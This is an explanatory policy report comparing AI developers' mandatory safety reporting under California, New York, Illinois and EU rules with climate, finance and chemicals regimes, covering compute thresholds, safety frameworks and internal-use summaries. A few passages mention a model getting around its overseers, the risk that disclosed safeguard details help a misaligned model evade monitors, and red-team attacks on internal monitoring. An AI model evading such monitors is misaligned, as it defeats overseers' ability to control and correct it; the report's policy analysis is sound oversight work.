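# Mandatory safety reporting for AI developers, compared with climate, finance and chemicals regulation

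## What a reporting regime is and how it fails

A reporting regime is the set of rules by which firms must record, disclose and prove facts about their conduct. Governments built the best-known ones for company accounts, industrial emissions and chemicals, and several are now building one for AI. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models with more computing power than a threshold set in law. The laws require them to write down how they manage severe risks, describe their new models and notify officials of serious incidents.

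The case for such laws starts from an information gap. A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran, what the model did in them and what its own staff use the model for, while everyone else knows only what the developer chooses to publish and what they can learn by using the released product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, concluded that frontier developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. It drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for the models' effects once in use.

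The gap is widest for models that stay inside the company. A model that a developer uses to automate its own research may be more capable than anything it has released, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Twenty opinions are weak evidence of what companies will do, but if companies do keep these models internal, outsiders will not even be able to test the most capable ones.

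Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of a model's weak points would help an attacker. More openness would also close only part of the gap, because there are things developers don't know either. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that researchers still dispute how to measure dangerous properties in a model and which ones should cause alarm. They write that reducing this uncertainty is arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now. A reporting rule for AI may therefore have to make developers investigate before they have anything to report.

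### The reporting chain

Every reporting regime depends on a chain of seven links: conduct, record, measurement, report, verification, reader and response. Take a factory that burns coal and has to report its carbon dioxide. The conduct is the burning. The record is a log of coal deliveries, which by the end of the year adds up to 50,000 tonnes. Measurement turns the record into the quantity that the regulator cares about:

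emissions = fuel burned × emission factor

The emission factor is the amount of carbon dioxide that one tonne of fuel gives off. With a factor of 2.4, the factory emitted 120,000 tonnes, and its manager reports that figure to the environment agency. Verification means checking a report against evidence that its author does not control. An outside verifier then gets invoices from the coal supplier and sends coal samples to a laboratory. An agency official reads the report, compares the figure with the factory's limit and responds, perhaps with a fine. The prospect of that response gives the owner a reason to burn less coal, so the chain leads back to conduct.

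Paper compliance means meeting the formal requirement without changing the conduct that the rule aims to change, and it can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the manager sends the laboratory only the lowest-carbon coal in the yard, and the factor comes back as 2.2. Reported emissions fall by 10,000 tonnes to 110,000, but the chimney emits as much as before, and every number in the report is documented. It is just as easy to imagine the other links breaking, for a factory or for an AI developer.

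| Link | A break at the factory | A similar break at an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | The factory buys its steam from a boiler next door that falls outside the rule | Staff use a model internally for months under a rule that applies only on release |
| Record | Coal from a second supplier never enters the log | Managers skip a test because they would have to disclose the result |
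| Measurement | The laboratory sees only the best coal | Testers make a weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability |
| Report | One total hides a boiler that runs far over its limit | A summary gives a verdict of "low risk" without the test results |
| Verification | The verifier re-adds the factory's own spreadsheet | The outside reviewer sees the developer's summary and never the model |
| Reader | Two officials receive 3,000 reports | Nobody in the receiving office can interpret the tests |
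| Response | The fine costs less than cleaner fuel | The agency learns of a danger and has no power to act |

A failure at the recording stage is the hardest to spot because it leaves no false document. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warned that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A related risk arises at the reporting stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists facts that developers should reveal about the models they use in-house, but concedes that developers could treat any such standard as the most they need to disclose.

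US nutrition labels give some idea of what happens when verification fails. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines them because advocates of AI disclosure often cite them as the model. The labels have a standard format, and a laboratory can measure what is in the food, which is much easier than measuring an AI model's ability to help build a weapon. Yet when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, as did the Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat and poultry labels. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Although these figures are old and do not show that the labels were useless to shoppers, they show that even a mandatory, standardized, measurable disclosure can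 be wrong about half the time if nobody keeps checking.

Shen and colleagues also describe an incentive against honest reporting under California's separate law on disclosing training data. A candid entry about copyrighted books could give evidence to a plaintiff. If a vague report carries a small penalty and a precise one could lead to a large lawsuit, a rational developer will write the vague one. A developer whose tests reveal a danger could face the same incentive.

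An accurate report can be useful even if it doesn't change what the firm does. Kolt and colleagues list three aims for AI reporting: to make people aware of risks, to push developers toward safer practice, and to give policymakers the information they need to write sensible rules. A factory that reports its emissions honestly but keeps burning coal has failed the second aim, though its report may serve the third if someone uses the figures.

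### Process, performance and harm

A rule can require a firm to report its process, its performance or harm that has occurred. Process reporting covers what the firm does to control a risk, such as a factory's schedule for servicing its boilers. Performance reporting covers the result, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide the factory emits. Harm reporting covers damage, such as an explosion that injured a worker. In AI, the rough equivalents are a developer's written safety plan, the results of its tests on a model, and its notice to the government after a serious incident.

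Process is the easiest of these to report and the easiest to fake, because a firm can follow a procedure exactly and still run a dangerous plant. Performance figures are closer to what the public cares about, but they are only as good as the measurement. Harm is hard to dispute, but it appears late, and a regulator who waits for it will act too late to prevent the catastrophes that the AI laws address, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

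Many regimes therefore extend harm reporting to near misses, events that could have caused damage but didn't. AI incident reporting was slow to include them. In 2024 Kolt and colleagues noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, recorded only tangible harms from systems already in use. It left out near misses and anticipated risks, and had little coverage of catastrophic risks.

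### The older regimes

Climate, finance and chemicals regulation have each had decades to find out which links break.

In climate policy, the model is emissions monitoring. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to reduce acid rain, requiring coal-fired power plants to install instruments that continuously measure the gases in their chimneys. The European Union, which had accepted greenhouse gas limits under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, opened its emissions trading system in 2005. Power plants and factories in the system report their emissions every year, an accredited outside verifier checks each report, and the operator gives up one permit for each tonne emitted.

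Modern American financial reporting took shape after the stock market crash of 1929. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 required companies that sell shares to the public to publish independently audited accounts. The energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001 and the telephone company WorldCom in 2002, after their auditors had approved false accounts. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which subjected auditors to inspection and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts.

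Chemicals regulation uses reporting both to publicize releases and as a condition of sale. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public list of how much of each hazardous chemical American plants release. In the European Union, manufacturers were selling tens of thousands of substances on which almost nobody had safety data. The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 bars firms from selling a chemical in quantity until they have registered such data.

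### From promises to law

AI reporting began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. For protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

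A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing would score the same as one with no security. This is a limit of the study, but the public could not tell the two kinds of company apart either, and neither the White House nor the companies had set up any way to monitor the promises.

The United States first tried to compel reports in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to inform the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the meantime, 20 companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024.

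In 2024, when it was unclear whether reporting would become law, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers send commercially sensitive details of training only to governments. Developers would share information on risks and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers, provided those developers also reported. Kolt and colleagues expected problems with inaccurate reports and with recipients who lacked the capacity to understand them. They suggested that under a voluntary scheme, companies might pay a deposit and earn it back by taking part in good faith. Under a legal one, the state could shield companies that report honestly from liability, fund the agencies that read the reports, and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

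California first tried a stronger approach with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans, imposed a legal duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, and let the state's attorney general sue for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three scholars to lead the study that became *The California Report*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that state bills then moved from liability toward transparency.

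Bommasani and colleagues published the final version in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". They argue that policy should draw on developers' expertise, because developers know their technology best, but should also let outsiders check developers' claims through independent evaluations, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

Much of the argument for the second half comes from the tobacco industry. By the early 1950s outside researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain the science was, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single mild line on the packet, and the companies had lobbied to keep it that short. Lawsuits eventually made their documents public, and in 1998 the four largest firms agreed to a settlement estimated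 to cost $200 billion or more over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues describe similar conduct by oil companies, whose scientists forecast global warming well while the companies publicly called such forecasts speculative.

They add that AI companies need not share those motives, and many have published safety plans without being asked. The comparison doesn't depend on motive, however, and in one respect AI looks worse, because scientists need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, whereas they could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission.

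Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, in September 2025. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA (2025), an online archive of AI legislation, the legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily. But the legislators judged that not all of this reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and concluded that the public needed mandatory, standardized and objective reports.

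SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in 2025 sets out steps that providers can use to show they comply. South Korea has a framework act aimed at AI in critical sectors. The US Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of September 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

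CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, found that the strictest American proposals failed and that those that became law closely match what the industry was already doing. That similarity helps explain why they passed. It also means that a leading developer can meet much of the new requirement by carrying on as before, so its compliance alone is weak evidence that the law changed anything.

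Sources disagree about whether California's law includes the "verify" half of "trust but verify". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A later Carnegie study, *Trust but Verify* (2026), is more favourable. It credits the approach with empowering public bodies to test companies' claims, but it also wants California to strengthen the system of outside evaluation on which such tests depend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would change developers' practices or the risks themselves.

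## Which developers have to report

Under the AI laws, whether a developer must report depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations were used to train its model. Training adjusts a model's weights, also called parameters, through a very large number of additions and multiplications. Models trained with more operations are generally more capable, and legislators have used the count as a proxy for danger.

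The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to exceed that amount. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large ones must publish a safety framework, summarize their risk tests and report on internal use. The act's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under the act for failing to report.

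New York and Illinois adopted the same two thresholds, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The European Union's requirements start at a much lower threshold. According to CSIS, developers must provide basic documentation for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the EU's tier for "systemic risk", they must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report incidents. The EU's AI Office can also designate individual smaller models for that tier.

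### Counting the operations

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most current language models:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and the training software needs about four more operations to work out the correction. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

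6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

The example model's initial training, at 9 × 10^25 operations, is nine times the EU's line and 10% below the American one. California also counts later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that developers once spent about 1% of their training operations on this later stage, and that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20%. With a 1% share, the example model's total is 9.1 × 10^25, and with a 10% share it is exactly 10^26. Neither total is covered, because the law applies only above the line. With a 20% share, the total is 1.125 × 10^26, and the developer has to report.

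Whether a model crosses the threshold can also depend on which operations are counted. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own practice answers and then trains on them. Suppose the example model writes and trains on 3 trillion tokens of practice answers. The training adds 9 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold of 10^26. Writing the answers takes another 3 × 10^24, and including those operations raises the total to 1.02 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan list whether to include them among several questions that a legal definition has to settle, along with whether to count a failed run that engineers restart from a saved copy. California's law leaves both questions open. States with the same threshold could count operations differently, so the same model might fall under the law in one state and not in another.

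Deciding who must report is also harder when a company builds on someone else's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, reads the statute as counting the computing operations the original developer used in training as well as the company's own. Airbnb makes heavy use of Qwen, a model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service, it could become a frontier developer, and it might not know, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing it used. But if officials ignored the original training, an AI company could fine-tune a near-frontier model without having to report. Curl would count all of the operations but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business.

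### How many developers the laws reach

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI was a large one. CSIS, however, put both companies above the revenue threshold for large developers. It cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, those estimates showed three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

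Even this short list is uncertain. An earlier count by Epoch AI, from about mid-2025, put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, too little to make OpenAI a frontier developer. Brookings, a think tank, wrote that no current model met the threshold, but also that five to eight companies fell under the law. Both statements could be true only if those companies had already started training larger models. The claim that no model met the threshold also conflicts with Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, one of the more precise figures on its list.

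The disagreement comes from missing data. If a developer publishes its parameter and token counts, or the number of chips it used and for how long, Epoch can calculate the operations. For many leading models, Epoch has to estimate them from test scores, using models whose computing is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 9 × 10^25 operations could have used anywhere from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The method does not work for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computing they use while answering. Epoch identified 33 models above the EU's threshold and another 22 that it thought were below it but could not rule out.

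The reporting rules do little to fill the gap. In California, a developer's transparency report must list the languages a model supports, but need not state the number of computing operations used to train it. Illinois will require large developers to file ownership statements with a state agency, which should at least give officials a list of names. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to keep a public list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

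There are probably more than two frontier developers. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment expected other major laboratories to cross the threshold soon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety plans in December 2025, so most of them had no publicly known duty under California's law.

### The company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the law to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI, rather than basing coverage on individual models. Their main example of the problem with model-based rules is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. The list of companies at the frontier changes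 more slowly than their models do, and legislators can keep track of it without understanding how training works.

A company-wide rule would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together. The law also wouldn't have to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. The company could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training or using.

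The main argument for a compute threshold is that training compute can be measured. Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops held in 2023, argued that the number of training operations is fairly easy to define and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, who can't afford such large training runs. Developers can also estimate the number before training begins, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute thresholds partly because they allow regulators to step in early. Another argument is that a model's danger doesn't depend on who owns it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the biggest companies will not be enough if hazardous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this.

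They respond more convincingly to the objection that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat such groups as one firm, and there are so few companies at the frontier that this would be easy to spot. They also advise against making dangerous abilities the trigger for reporting, since that would give developers more reason not to test for them.

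The state laws mix the two approaches but keep some of the weaknesses of each. Even a company above both thresholds must write its framework and reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so its small reasoning models are not covered. The revenue threshold can also miss a major AI laboratory. One that raised billions from investors, trained an enormous model and used it only in-house might have no revenue, and so would owe California no safety framework, whereas a test based on research spending would cover it.

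### Lines in climate and chemicals law

The US greenhouse gas reporting programme, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up in 2009, requires most types of industrial site to report once they emit the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This threshold measures harm directly, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. A factory that gets below it by burning less coal has achieved what climate policy intends. A site can stop reporting only after five consecutive years under 25,000 tonnes, or three consecutive years under 15,000.

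REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, uses tonnage as a rougher proxy. A firm must register a substance once it makes or imports one tonne a year, and must provide more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is some guide to how many people a chemical might reach, but not to how poisonous it is. The EU partly corrected for this when it phased in registration. The first deadline, in 2010, applied to substances above 1,000 tonnes, but to known carcinogens from one tonne. The bands also add duties in steps as a firm's output grows, whereas in California most duties take effect together at $500 million.

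The number of operations used to train a model is a worse proxy for risk than the tonnage of a chemical, because developers keep learning to get more capability out of each operation, while a tonne of benzene is as toxic now as it was in 2006.

### Staying below the line

The best evidence that firms deliberately stay below thresholds comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law passed after the Enron scandal. Section 404 requires checks on a company's internal accounting controls. Regulators repeatedly delayed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's part of the checks.

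Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared control firms with companies that were exempt because outsiders held less than $75 million of their shares. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings. All of this helps a company stay below the threshold, but gloomy announcements may only make it look smaller, without shrinking it as cutting investment does.

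*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) measured the rule's costs by comparing companies just above and just below the share-value threshold for compliance. For the comparison to work, the two groups had to be otherwise alike, but some companies had managed their share values to stay below the threshold. Iliev therefore sorted companies by their 2002 values, from before the threshold existed. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees, led companies to report earnings more cautiously, and on balance lowered small firms' market value.

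A leading AI developer is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework, since the paperwork costs little compared with $500 million in revenue. It is more likely to count creatively to stay below a threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the way many people split large sums into smaller ones after the US required banks to report transactions above $10,000. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more computing on each answer. California counts later training, which should catch some of the fine-tuning, but no existing regime counts the computing used to produce answers. In the paper's rough illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one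 that reasons at length and tries many answers.

Developers could also stay under the threshold through distillation, by training a small model to imitate a large one. Curl suggests that California may need to add the large model's operations to the small one's total, though he admits that tracing them would be hard.

### Narrowing the scope after enactment

Legislators can also change the reporting threshold after companies have started to prepare. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 would have required about 50,000 companies to report on their environmental and social effects. The largest listed companies, banks and insurers published their first reports in 2025. That February the European Commission, worried about competitiveness, proposed to exempt about 80% of the companies in scope, and in April the EU postponed the start for those that had not yet reported.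 The final amendment, adopted in February 2026, exempted more companies than the Commission had proposed, leaving only those with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in yearly turnover.

Most of the companies the directive originally covered will therefore never file a report under it, and nobody will learn whether reporting would have changed what they did. Companies that prepared early spent money they could have saved by waiting, which gives companies a reason to delay preparing for the next reporting law. The American greenhouse gas reporting programme may shrink in the same way, because the EPA proposed in September 2025 to end it for most industries.

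California narrowed its law's coverage before passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Raising a size threshold is a convenient concession because it exempts a whole class of firms without changing any of the duties in the text.

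### Thresholds that age badly

A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations becomes outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models cross it, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Better training methods also let models with dangerous abilities stay below it, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation by computing power. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the American threshold, and would fall below the EU's a year later.

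| What triggers the duty | Effect as each operation buys more capability |
| --- | --- |
| Training operations | Dangerous models slip below the line |
| Training cost in dollars | They slip below sooner, because a dollar also buys more operations |
| Company revenue | Little direct effect, but laboratories that sell little escape throughout |
| Company spending on AI research | Leading companies stay in while they keep spending, but cheap imitators escape |
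| Designation by a regulator | The regulator can add a small model, if it learns that the model is dangerous |

Toner and Fist note that "frontier" might mean either the most advanced models at a given moment or every model above some level of risk. A computing threshold that rises with the technology suits the first meaning, but it exempts older models from reporting even though they are as dangerous as before.

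The EU can adjust its coverage more quickly than California. The Commission can change its computing threshold without new legislation, and it can designate models below the threshold, which allows it to cover efficient ones. California's law requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions annually. The department took public comments until June 2026 and must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify, but only the legislature can adopt them.

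## Safety frameworks and reports that developers write themselves

A large frontier developer in California must write three recurring documents: a safety framework, a transparency report for each new model, and a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The legislature chose the subjects these documents cover, but the developer decides what to promise on each one, and the state can penalize it for breaking those promises. New York and Illinois copied this arrangement almost word for word, while the European Union also requires the developer's plan to meet a standard.

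### The safety framework

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive lists ten topics that a framework must address. Four deal directly with dangerous models:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards that apply once a model crosses a threshold
- the review of both before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers

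The other six are more about how the company runs itself. They cover how it uses outside experts, secures unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, makes staff follow the plan through internal governance, uses national and international standards, and sets criteria for updating the framework.

The developer must publish the framework on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule may allow a developer to weaken its framework, release a model under the weaker version, and tell the public up to 30 days after the change.

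The list of topics sets no minimum standard for any of them. Suppose two developers write about biological weapons. One promises that if its model outscores the median virologist on a named test, it will delay the release until outside experts have spent 100 hours trying and failing to get past the safeguards. The other promises to consider appropriate safeguards where a model's capabilities warrant them. Both have described their approach, but only the first promise is specific enough for anyone to tell if the developer breaks it.

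The amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of the California bill required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final version requires each developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030.

New York's wording is a little stronger. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments dealt with her objection by bringing the act into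 line with California's. The amendments also let a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York's officials could ask for more without new legislation.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

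In this report, a large developer has to summarize only the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so a developer that planned few tests will have little to report. The framework also sets out how the developer decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

A developer may put the required information in a system card, the technical document that leading companies already publish with a new model. System cards can be far more informative than the law requires. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) names the three tests used to judge the model's hacking ability and describes the weaknesses of each. On a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, it reports a score of 90%, compared with 87% for the previous model, and discloses that technical problems limited the test to 34 of the 40 challenges. A one-paragraph summary without these details might also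 have satisfied SB 53.

Developers can publish the report on the day they release the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. The law defines release as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company never needs a report.

Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare results across companies.

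### The summary of internal use

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. In New York and Illinois, the receiving agency must agree to a different schedule. All three states exempt these summaries from public records laws, so the public will not see them.

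The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that carried out no assessment during the quarter would seem to have nothing to summarize. The framework must cover how the developer assesses internal risks, and the developer must follow it, but the developer decides how often to carry out those assessments.

None of the state laws lists what a summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Charnock and colleagues, suggests what to include. The paper covers any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. A definition limited to models that only the developer can use would miss a released model that also helps build its successor.

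Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories:

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How the model relates to released ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of the company's internal computing that goes to internal models |
| Usage | The tasks the model performs; whether it works unsteered for seconds or for days; the share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews |
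| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the model; whether anyone has deliberately tried to get the model past the monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; what the company plans to do if the model behaves worryingly |

Several of these are numbers that an official could track over time. If the share of training changes that a person reviews fell from 90% to 20% in a year, the drop would be a warning even if every quarterly summary concluded that the risk was low.

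Charnock and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of disclosure. Figures on computing use could reveal a new training run to competitors well before the model's release. News that one company had moved much of its computing to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. The recommended tests are difficult and expensive to run reliably, and the best models may soon score too high on them for the results to be informative.

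Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. Some of this already happens. Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model. It also let a researcher from the evaluation group METR spend three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems, and he found several new vulnerabilities. Even confidential reports could cause trouble for a developer, since a regulator may object to a model working for days without supervision. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers are better off finding such problems early. This is true for developers that want to fix the problems, but it gives others little reason to be candid.

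### The European version

In the EU, developers write the equivalent documents under the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing the code is optional, and developers can show in other ways that they meet the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's underlying rules have applied to new models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

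Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping the systemic risks from their models "acceptable", in the European Commission's words. The developer still writes the framework and decides which risks to accept, but officials can object if the framework falls short of the state of the art. The American laws provide no such basis for objecting. The Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

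A signatory must also send the EU's AI Office a model report before putting a model on the market. According to BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report covers how the developer identified and analysed systemic risks. It must also describe how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models, so officials get some information on internal use.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
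| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Describe how it "approaches" the same ten | Keep systemic risks acceptable, using state-of-the-art methods |
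| Framework review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | At least every 12 months |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release, with machine-readable risk summaries | To the AI Office, before the model goes on the market |
| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months to the Office of Emergency Services | Summary every three months to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Summary every three months to the Emergency Management Agency | Description of internal use in the model report |
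| Who approves a different schedule | Nobody; the developer gives notice | The office | The agency | Not applicable |

A developer that operates in all three states should mostly be able to use one set of documents, because the differences between the states' requirements are small. The main difference is in Illinois, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes will also require a yearly outside audit.

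### Regulation by plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) gave this approach its usual name in *Management-Based Regulation*. The regulator orders a factory's owner to study the plant's hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Under other approaches, the regulator might require a particular filter, or cap emissions and let the owner decide how to stay below the cap. American meat plants have worked under a management-based rule since the 1990s, identifying each point where contamination could enter and planning a control for it.

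Coglianese and Lazer argued that the approach suits industries where firms differ too much for one technical rule and regulators cannot easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, because developers train and safeguard their models in different ways and there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe.

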